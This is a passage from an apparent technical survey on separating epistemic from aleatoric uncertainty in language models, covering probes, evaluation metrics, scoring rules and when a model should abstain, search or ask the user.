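1. Run both models on the text and compute the entropy of each one's prediction for every token.
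2. Keep only tokens for which the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits, about as uncertain as an even choice among four to eight tokens.
3. Label a token epistemic if the large model's entropy is below 0.2 bits, and aleatoric if it is within 0.1 bits of the small model's. Discard all the others.
4. Discard further tokens until the two groups are the same size and each preceding token is equally common in both.

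The second step matters most because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so without it a probe could do well by estimating only the small model's total uncertainty. The fourth step stops the probe from relying on simple cues, such as a full stop, which almost anything can follow.

The researchers trained linear probes on the small model's activations for Wikipedia text, then tested them on Wikipedia and on three other kinds of text without further training. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two groups of tokens apart. It includes a pair of models from another family, Pythia.

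| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Computer code | European Parliament proceedings | Question-and-answer forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Ranking the Wikipedia tokens by the small model's own entropy gave an AUROC of only 0.54 for the LLaMA pairs. The activations therefore contain information about the kind of uncertainty, beyond how much of it there is. This information seems easy to extract, since adding a hidden layer to the probe did not improve results on the LLaMA pairs. The results on code and parliamentary proceedings make it unlikely that the probes had merely learned which Wikipedia topics contain many names and dates.

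But the task was artificially easy because the third step removed every token on which the large model was only moderately confident. When Ahdritz and colleagues put these tokens back and divided the groups at 1 bit, the AUROC for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 0.93 to 0.83. Close to the dividing line, the probe did no better than chance. Real text also contains unequal numbers of the two kinds of token. On unbalanced text, most of the tokens that the method flagged as epistemic were epistemic, but it missed many other epistemic tokens.

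### Testing whether the model copies a suggestion

The same researchers tried a second method that needs no labels or training. It is based on the idea that a suggested answer should change a model's prediction only if the model lacks knowledge, as with the model split between Canberra and Sydney.

The method builds a separate prompt for each of the small model's most likely next tokens. Each prompt contains the original text, the candidate token, a document separator, and the original text again, in that order. The small model then predicts the next token. If it becomes nearly certain with any candidate, the method counts the uncertainty as epistemic. The score is the lowest entropy across all the candidates.

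To find out whether a language model could behave this way, the researchers trained a small one on invented questions. Half the questions had a fixed answer, a random bit chosen once, and the other half had a new random bit as the answer each time. A marker in each question showed which kind it was. The trained model copied suggested answers to the fixed-answer questions, whether or not they were right, and ignored suggestions for the others.

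Results on real text were much weaker. With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's entropy. Removing the separator between the two copies of the text lowered the AUROC to 0.56. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the separator makes the first copy resemble another document that supplies the missing fact. The method failed on Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54.

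### Whether a larger model shows what is knowable

Ahdritz and colleagues judged both methods against the larger model's confidence, which is an imperfect guide to what anyone could know. If neither model has learned where the medieval bishop was born, both spread their probability over several towns. The uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even if a document in an archive records the answer. The opposite error occurs when the larger model has memorized a passage that could just as well have continued differently. They acknowledge both problems and describe the aleatoric group as a catch-all that includes facts neither model knows.

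If epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that obtainable information would remove, these labels count as obtainable only what the larger model gained from its size and training. The models within each family share their training data, so the probe mainly detects what a larger model could have learned from much the same text. This is useful for deciding whether to pass a question to a larger model, but less useful for deciding whether to look for a new source, because a fact missing from the shared data gets the wrong label.

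The experiments don't cover confident mistakes, because the researchers kept only tokens on which the small model was noticeably unsure. If the model was certain that the bishop came from Lyon, for example, they excluded that token even if the model was wrong.

Using an even larger model might not improve the labels much. Results with the 30B and 65B models were nearly the same. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a larger model has learned more facts, which should make the labels more accurate, but has also memorized more text and learned subtler patterns, which makes its confidence harder to predict.

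For the most capable model in existence, there is no larger model to provide labels. A developer cannot directly reuse a probe from a smaller model, because the probe's weights fit only that model's activations. The copying test is still available, but its lowest LLaMA score, 0.61, came when the small model was the 30B one. That may be partly because the 30B and 65B models have learned much of the same information.

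Another possibility is to use questions whose form shows what kind of uncertainty a model should have. For example, the question of who wrote a particular book has one right answer, while a request for a book by a particular author often has several. Ahdritz and colleagues tried this, but could not write a varied enough set of questions or get the models to respond as expected.

A developer might also replace the larger model with the same model given relevant documents. In one example from Kadavath and colleagues, their model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised this to 78%. If documents make a model confident, its earlier uncertainty was probably epistemic, even if no model has learned the fact. The labels would depend on finding the right documents, and a misleading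 document could also make the model confident.

### A signal for familiar names

Probes show that activations contain information about uncertainty, but not that the model uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does by changing the activations. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into a few components out of many thousands. Each component is a direction, a fixed pattern across the activations, and often corresponds to something recognizable.

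Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for directions that were active for one group and not the other across all four categories. One direction was active for the player LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for a made-up player called Wilson Brown and for "Turquoise Submarine", which the Beatles never recorded.

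Adding the "unknown" direction to the activations of the smallest model made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in larger models. The added amounts were about twice the normal size of the activations, so the experiments show that these directions can control refusals, but not how much they do so in ordinary use.

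Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in a base model, and the same directions affected refusals in the version trained for chat. This suggests that the model learned a signal for unfamiliar names while training to predict text, and that later training connected that signal to refusing.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default because a group of internal features, active for any question, inclines it to say it has too little information. When a question is about something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default and the model answers. For an unknown name, Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the default and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite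 consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

According to Anthropic, the mechanism can also misfire on its own when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. Recognizing the name suppresses the default refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. The medieval bishop's name may be familiar enough to have this effect if he appears in many lists of bishops but no text gives his birthplace.

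This signal is closer to epistemic uncertainty than semantic entropy is, because a request can have many good answers without containing an unfamiliar name. But it shows whether the model recognizes a subject, and a model can recognize a subject without having learned a particular fact about it. The signal also wouldn't help with a hard calculation that involves no names. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding the result takes a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words.

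### Artificial uncertainty

Probes trained on correctness need examples of the model being wrong, and these are getting harder to find. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) reports that writing the 398 difficult science questions in one version of the GPQA test cost about $120,000. If a model answers nearly every training question correctly, the probe may learn to output high confidence for every question.

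Hager and colleagues reproduced this problem with three fairly recent models: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. They trained linear probes on 1,000 easy questions, which each model answered with over 90% accuracy, and tested the probes on GPQA. Llama got only 25% of the GPQA questions right, and a probe that read its activations before it answered had a calibration error of 0.73. A probe that reported about 98% confidence on every question would have the same error.

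The researchers propose making the model temporarily worse, for example with dropout or with unlearning, which trains the model to do worse on chosen questions. The damaged model makes mistakes on easy questions, so a probe can learn what its activations look like when it is wrong. The researchers then apply the probe to the original model.

The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained using dropout. The test questions are from GPQA, and all the probes read the activations after the answer.

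| Model | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, dropout | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Dropout made the probes less overconfident but hardly better at identifying wrong answers. On a second set of hard questions, it also improved calibration in most cases, while the AUROC rose in some and fell in others. The ordinary probes generalized much better to new questions of similar difficulty than to the hard questions of GPQA, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on easy questions from a different source.

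Hager and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). For Llama on GPQA, dropout improved the score from 0.49 to 0.23, where lower is better. But always predicting 25%, the model's actual accuracy, would have scored 0.19. Nobody would know that accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows how little the probe had learned about individual questions. None of the three models was trained to reason at length before answering, so these results may not apply to reasoning models.

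To compare the two kinds of uncertainty, the researchers also trained probes to recognize ambiguous questions, without damaging the model, and used these probes to predict wrong answers. For Llama on GPQA, the AUROC of the probe that read activations after the answer fell from 0.69 to 0.44, below chance. The ambiguity probe had a lower AUROC than the ordinary one in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, test and reading position. This suggests that a model's activations represent ambiguity differently from missing knowledge. However, the ambiguous questions were general questions based on Wikipedia, while the test questions were about science, so the change of subject may explain part of the drop.

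## How to check that an estimate measures ignorance

Nobody can observe epistemic uncertainty directly. A question about a medieval bishop has a right answer, but there is no record of how much a given model doesn't know about him. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that no true value exists even in principle, because epistemic uncertainty depends on the learner's assumptions and prior knowledge and is not a property of the data.

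Researchers usually check whether an estimate is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The standard score, AUROC, is the share of wrong-right pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty. Suppose a model gives three right answers, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 bits, and two wrong ones, with 0.5 and 1.2 bits. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.5.

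AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so doubling all of them can change calibration but not AUROC. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model that always reported its overall accuracy as its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

### Why total uncertainty passes the test

Most question sets in these tests have exactly one right answer per question, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. A measure of total uncertainty, such as semantic entropy, can therefore get a high AUROC without separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

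Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain this mathematically. Write $p^*$ for the true distribution of answers and $p$ for the model's. The model's expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2 p(y)=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If only one answer is right, the aleatoric part is zero, and the epistemic part is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives to that answer.

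When a question has one right answer, a widely spread prediction always means high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a model's entropy over two possible answers is 0.9 bits, neither has a probability above 0.684. One of them is right, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty is at least 0.55 bits.

Second, a concentrated prediction usually means low epistemic uncertainty if the model is accurate on average. When the entropy is below 0.47 bits, one answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the loss is at least 3.3 bits, so a model with a low average loss can't make many such mistakes. For example, if the average loss is 0.5 bits and 80% of predictions are this concentrated, at most 19% of those can be wrong. This guarantee is weak for questions about common misconceptions, where even a good model may have a high average loss.

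The mutual-information term of an ensemble cannot exceed its total entropy, so a high value also implies a widely spread prediction, and the first result applies again. Both measures should therefore have a high AUROC on these questions, so a high AUROC is not evidence that either one measures only ignorance.

A low AUROC is more informative, because when a question has only one right answer, a good epistemic estimate should at least find the errors that the model is unsure about. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) presents an epistemic estimate for language models that takes little compute. Its AUROC averaged 0.52 across models on one set of questions and 0.55 on another, which is close to chance. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* uses the same approximation because it found no other that was tractable for models of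 this size.

### Questions with several right answers

To test estimates where aleatoric uncertainty is present, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a true probability for each answer. They took 468 questions from the MAQA collection and 2,553 from AmbigQA, then counted how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's key words. A model checked that the passages stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

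They then computed each model's epistemic uncertainty from the formula above and measured how well different estimates ranked the questions by it. Their score works like AUROC, but it compares pairs of questions with different true epistemic uncertainty instead of pairs of wrong and right answers. The table gives the range of scores across three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and their chat versions. TriviaQA, the comparison set, has one right answer per question.

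| Methods | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on one model's answers | 0.69–0.91 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Probes | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble's scores fell the most, from the most consistent on TriviaQA to chance on MAQA. The probes' scores fell the least, partly because they started lower. Iterative prompting was designed for questions with several answers, but it scored 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA, hardly better than semantic entropy.

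On the questions with the most aleatoric uncertainty, many estimates tended to be lower when the models' ignorance was greater. When a question has many right answers, a model that spreads its probability widely may be close to the true distribution. Low entropy then indicates error, because the model puts most of its probability on a single answer.

The problem was worse in larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, semantic entropy scored 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on MAQA with the 1-billion-parameter model, but 0.91 and 0.55 with the 12-billion-parameter model. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model has often learned none of the correct answers, so its outputs vary widely and its entropy still reflects ignorance.

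These true probabilities may measure something other than knowledge. A model that always names Elsa when asked for a princess in *Frozen* gives Anna a probability of zero, so its epistemic uncertainty is infinite by this formula, even if it has learned that Anna is a princess too. This matters most for the chat models, which gave the same answer every time to most questions. But the base models' scores also fell, with semantic entropy at 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA. Counting passages in two other large text collections gave similar results. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would converge on these frequencies with unlimited data.

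In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) avoid this objection by marking each answer as right or wrong. They wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers, for example by asking for one winner of an award within a range of years. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 48% to 62%, while its confidence, measured by how well its sampled answers agreed, fell from 51% to 36%. The AUROC of most of the 15 methods they tested fell when they mixed questions with different numbers of right answers. Asking the model whether its own answer was correct gave steadier confidence but did not identify errors very well on any of the questions.

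Tomov and colleagues also present a theoretical argument against ensembles. Suppose each member is certain of a different answer, but all the answers are equally likely. The mutual-information term is then at its maximum, yet the epistemic part is zero by their formula because the average prediction is exactly right. This argument seems weaker than the experiments, because the ensemble does lack knowledge: it wrongly predicts that two independent answers to the same question will always match. The formula gives zero despite this error only because it evaluates predictions of one answer at a time.

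### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Another approach is to compare questions a model should be able to answer with questions whose answers it cannot know. In *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025) tested twelve uncertainty measures on answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. The first kind of question was about short stories included in the prompt. The second kind, from a dataset called ALCUNA, was about invented organisms that cannot appear in any training text. The researchers treated uncertainty on the first kind as aleatoric and on the second as epistemic.

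Their score, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much average answer quality improves when a system discards the most uncertain answers first. It is 1 for the best possible order, 0 for a random order, and negative for an order worse than random. They conclude that measures based on token probabilities work best on familiar questions, while measures based on distance from the training data or the model's own judgement of its answer work better on unfamiliar ones.

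The second half of this conclusion depends on who graded the answers. The table gives the scores of three measures on the invented organisms.

| Measure | Graded by Gemma | Graded by Vicuna | Graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data (Mahalanobis) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Average token entropy | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.71 |
| Model's own judgement of its answer | −0.03 | −0.75 | 0.33 |

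When humans graded the answers, average token entropy scored best of the twelve measures, so a measure of total uncertainty may have worked best on the questions that were supposed to need an epistemic one. The division into two kinds is also doubtful. If a model misreads a story in its prompt, the error does not come from randomness in the story, and a better model would not make it.

Recognizing unfamiliar inputs is a poor test of an epistemic estimate. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained 17 methods on chemical measurements of white wines and checked whether their epistemic estimates were higher for red wines. They ranked the methods on this test and compared the ranking with one from synthetic data, where they knew the true epistemic uncertainty. The agreement was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means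 identical rankings and 0.5 means no association. But most red wines are chemically far from white ones, which makes them easy to detect. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at the same distance from the training data, the agreement fell to between 0.49 and 0.64.

### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, its two estimates should not rank every input in almost the same order. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods, including ensembles and dropout, and computed the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10,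 which has smaller images. Using the epistemic estimate to pick out the images a model had not learned would therefore select nearly the same images as using the aleatoric one.

Some correlation between ignorance and ambiguity is real, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a classifier has less data on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of 0.45 at most. When they paired a measure of distance from the training data with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.15 on the same images.

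The problem may be smaller outside image classification. Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, found an average correlation of 0.42 between the true values in their synthetic tables of numbers. The two estimates from an ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, while those from a method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00. A low correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because two columns of random numbers would also have one. The methods with the least excess correlation did not give the most accurate estimates.

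Nahum and colleagues ran a related test on language models, using input clarification and similar methods that compute both kinds of uncertainty from a model's answers. The linear correlation between the two estimates varied by model and question set, and reached about 0.5 with the method from *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025). Estimating ambiguity from the clarifications alone significantly reduced the correlation in 62% of 32 comparisons. These methods don't use ensembles, so the test doesn't show whether an ensemble of language models would have correlations as high as those on ImageNet.

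### Why prediction loss does not reward honesty

Some networks are meant to learn their own epistemic uncertainty during training. Such a network outputs a *second-order distribution*, which is a distribution over probabilities, instead of a single probability. For example, it might put half its weight on a 5% chance of rain and half on a 95% chance. A narrow distribution is supposed to mean that the network has little epistemic uncertainty.

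This approach copies a method that works for ordinary probabilities. With a suitable loss, a forecaster gets the lowest average loss by reporting the true probability. Bengs and colleagues show that the losses proposed for second-order distributions don't have this property. A common choice is to average the loss over the probabilities in the distribution. If it rains, the network that is split between 5% and 95% has a loss of 4.32 bits for the 5% and 0.07 for the 95%, which averages 2.20. The average is the same if it stays dry. A network that puts all its weight on 50% has a loss of only 1 bit either way. Training therefore pushes the network towards false certainty. After seven heads in ten tosses, the best report under this loss is complete certainty that the chance of heads is 70%, just as it would be after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

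A different loss would not solve the problem. In a follow-up, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the result to loss functions in general. Suppose a learner gives weight $w_\theta$ to each plausible model $p_\theta$ and reports a second-order distribution $R$. If $L(R,y)$ is the loss when the outcome is $y$, the learner's expected loss is

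$$\sum_\theta w_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,L(R,y)=\sum_y \bar p(y)\,L(R,y)$$

The right-hand side depends on the learner's beliefs only through the average prediction $\bar p$. So for any given report, a forecaster who is certain the probability is 50% expects the same loss as one who is split evenly between 5% and 95%. Any report that is best for one is also best for the other, so no loss function can make both prefer to report their true beliefs.

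Developers often add a penalty for narrow distributions, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the penalty's strength. For one particular penalty, the best report is the correct Bayesian one, but it still depends on the choice of prior.

The argument assumes one outcome per prediction. With two independent outcomes, the forecasters' expectations differ, so training on pairs of answers can work where ordinary training cannot. For the same reason, a benchmark that averages such a loss over questions with one recorded answer each cannot reward an accurate second-order distribution.

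### Substitutes for the missing truth

Researchers have several partial substitutes for a true value of epistemic uncertainty.

| Substitute | What it can test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with known probabilities | The error of each prediction | Real questions may be different |
| Synthetic data with known plausible models | The epistemic estimate itself | The true value depends on a chosen prior |
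| A larger model's confidence | What a larger model could learn from similar text | Both models may lack the same fact |
| Several independent answers per question | Joint predictions | Few datasets have them |
| Gains in a practical task | Usefulness for that task | A wrong estimate may still be useful |

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes text tasks of the first kind. In one, a model reads a report about an AI worker that may have leaked a secret letter by placing it at a certain position in a 16-letter code. The worker does this half the time, and otherwise the code is random. Suppose the model learns that the secret letter is one of eight, and the letter at that position is among them. This would always happen if the worker leaked the letter, and 8 times in 26 if it didn't. The probability of a leak is therefore 1/(1 + 8/26), or 0.765, so the error of any other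 prediction is known.

Comparing a model's predictions with exact probabilities reveals errors that a single outcome would hide. Dai and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna up to 50 example cases with their outcomes on a task about whether a journal will accept a paper. The examples made its predictions worse, raising their average distance from the true probabilities from 0.20 to 0.41. This kind of test measures only the model's error. Testing an epistemic estimate also requires checking that the estimate is higher where the error is larger.

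Wizgall and colleagues come closer to testing the estimate itself by using synthetic data. They kept the inputs from 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from a known distribution over possible functions, so they could calculate which functions remained plausible after training. They define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of those functions' values plus the squared difference between the model's prediction and their average. If the plausible values are 8 and 12, the variance is 4. A model that predicts 13 is 3 away from the average of 10, which adds 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 4 + 9 = 13.

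The rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 across the 17 methods, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method tracked the spread better than the total, so they tended to miss errors in the model's own prediction. The equivalent in language models would be a mistake that every member of an ensemble shares. The experiments used fairly small models to predict numbers, so the exact correlations may not apply to text.

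Tests with several answers per question can use real data, but the number of answers limits what they can show. Two answers per question are enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities among similar questions, but not their whole distribution. Dai and colleagues found that a model could accurately predict a few repeated answers and still be far from the true distribution of probabilities. Suppose every question in a group is like the toss of a fair coin. With two answers each, about a quarter of the questions will have two heads and a quarter two tails, so the observed share of heads will differ from the true probability by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.04 for 100 answers each.

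Some checks can be done without knowing the correct answers. If a user asks where the director of a certain film was born, the model has to identify the director and then recall the birthplace. Including the director's name in the prompt makes the question easier, so the model's confidence should not fall. Matta and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers, and found that confidence fell for 31% of such questions. Some of these drops may be sampling noise. A model whose confidence never changes would pass this check, so passing does not show that an estimate is good.

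If only performance on a practical task matters, the most direct test is to use the estimate for that task. The result is weak evidence about the estimate itself, as Wizgall and colleagues argue, because a wrong estimate can succeed at the task and a perfect one can fail. In the experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, the best method for detecting corrupted images had been trained on corruptions of exactly the same severity, and its advantage disappeared when the severity changed. Finding out whether a task needs the epistemic part of the uncertainty would require rerunning it with total uncertainty instead and comparing the results.

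## Declining to answer

For abstention, part of the comparison between total and epistemic uncertainty requires only arithmetic. The result depends on what the model can do besides answering.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points, and declining earns 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

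which is above zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. If mistakes cost nothing, $k$ is 0 and any guess with a chance of being right is better than silence. The threshold is 0.5 for $k=1$, 0.75 for $k=3$ and 0.9 for $k=9$.

The rule depends only on $p$, which comes from the model's final prediction, so total uncertainty is enough. With $k=3$, a model that gives heads and tails 50% each should decline to predict a coin toss, because a guess has an expected score of −1. The same applies to a model that is evenly split over whether *kichwa* means head or tail. This supports Hüllermeier and Waegeman's remark that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent forced to decide. They mention refusal as an exception, but if refusing scores 0 whatever the source of uncertainty, it is another option in the forced decision.

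The rule depends on $p$, the probability that the answer is right, and the spread of possible answers can be a poor estimate of it. When a user asks for suggestions for a cat's name, semantic entropy is high but $p$ is close to 1, so a system that declined whenever entropy was high would refuse the request. An estimate of zero epistemic uncertainty would prevent that mistake, but so would a good estimate of $p$.

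An ensemble can also improve the decision without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one model gives Lyon a probability of 0.99 as the medieval bishop's birthplace and four others give it 0. The average is about 0.2, so with $k=3$ the system should decline. The disagreement affects this decision only through the average.

### Looking the answer up

If the model can also consult a source, the value of doing so, before subtracting the penalty for searching, is the expected score afterwards minus the best expected score now.

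Suppose a correct answer to a yes-or-no question scores 1, a wrong answer loses $k=3$ points, and declining scores 0. Two equally plausible models give "yes" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. The average is 0.5, so without more information the best choice is to decline. Learning which model is right would allow an answer with a 0.95 probability of being correct and an expected score of 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80, so the information is worth 0.80 points. For a fair coin, all the plausible models give 0.5, so learning which is right is worth 0.

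The value for the split case also depends on the penalty:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Best score now | Best score after learning which model is right | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mutual-information term is 0.71 bits in every row, including the bottom one, where even the better-informed model is not sure enough to answer.

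The option to search can also change what a model should do when its confidence is fairly high. A model that assigns 80% probability to an answer passes the 0.75 threshold, with an expected score of 0.2. If the answer is in a reliable reference book, looking it up raises the score to 1, minus the points deducted for searching. If the question is instead how a coin that lands heads 80% of the time will fall, no book helps and the model should answer "heads" immediately. When a search always finds the correct answer and deducts $c$ points, answering immediately is better only if $p > 1 - c/(1+k)$. If a search deducts 0.1 points and $k=3$, that threshold is 0.975.

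A system that estimates only its total uncertainty could search whenever that uncertainty is high. Suppose half of these high-uncertainty questions resemble the split case and the other half the coin. If each search deducts 0.1 points, searching every time gains 0.30 points per question on average, and searching only in the split cases gains 0.35. If each search deducts 0.5 points, searching every time loses 0.10, while searching only in the split cases still gains 0.15. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore helps little when the search penalty is small and more when it is large.

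### What to do instead of answering

The best alternative to a doubtful answer depends on where the missing information is, if it exists at all.

| Reason for the uncertainty | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| A source within reach has the fact | The meaning of *kichwa* | Search |
| The user has the missing detail | Which country's film release date | Ask the user |
| The fact exists, but no available source has it | A birthplace recorded only in an unscanned archive | Decline, and say that the answer may exist elsewhere |
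| The outcome is random | The next toss of a fair coin | Say that nobody can know, and give the probability |
| Several answers are right | A name for a cat | Give one answer or list several |

In the first three rows, the uncertainty is epistemic relative to somebody's information, though the model itself cannot reduce it in the third. In the last two rows, it is aleatoric. All five can have the same total uncertainty, so a system that uses only the total might search for the result of a coin toss or tell a user that nobody knows what *kichwa* means.

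Listing answers can also resolve an ambiguous question. If the model knows the film's release date in both countries the user might mean, it can give each date with its country. This saves the user a reply, although asking which country the user means is better when there are dozens of possibilities. A list of towns where the bishop might have been born is less useful, because the user would still have to find out which one is right.

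An estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone is not enough to choose a row, because it could be the same whether the fact is in a dictionary, known to the user or in the archive.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers have had little incentive to make models follow even the simple threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", which makes $k$ zero. The paper proves that under such grading, declining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair response with invented facts.

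Guessing starts in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, a calibrated base model should invent answers at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline these questions, but benchmarks that give no credit for declining discourage this. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than declining when the search fails.

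*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess in a quiz and decline when mistakes are serious. The paper tested this on 4,326 short factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers are inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties, it improved every model's score at every penalty.

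The models were still overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

The safeguard measures only how much a model's answers vary, which is part of its total uncertainty, but this was enough to help on questions with a single right answer. Burns (2025) objects in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* that penalties on the final response ignore how a model spreads its probability, for example between wrong answers and "I don't know".

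### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The main measure was how often a model declined when it should have. Stating a caveat or pointing out the missing detail also counted as declining.

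The leading models did fairly well on questions whose answers nobody knows, but had trouble with the other types. Under the definitions used here, the missing weight is epistemic uncertainty that the model could remove by asking the user one question. The models therefore did worse when asking would have helped than when nothing would have. Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined about equally often.

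Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed necessary information. Giving one of the reasoning models up to 4,096 tokens to think instead of 512 made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The researchers suspect that rewarding only correct final answers biases models towards definite answers.

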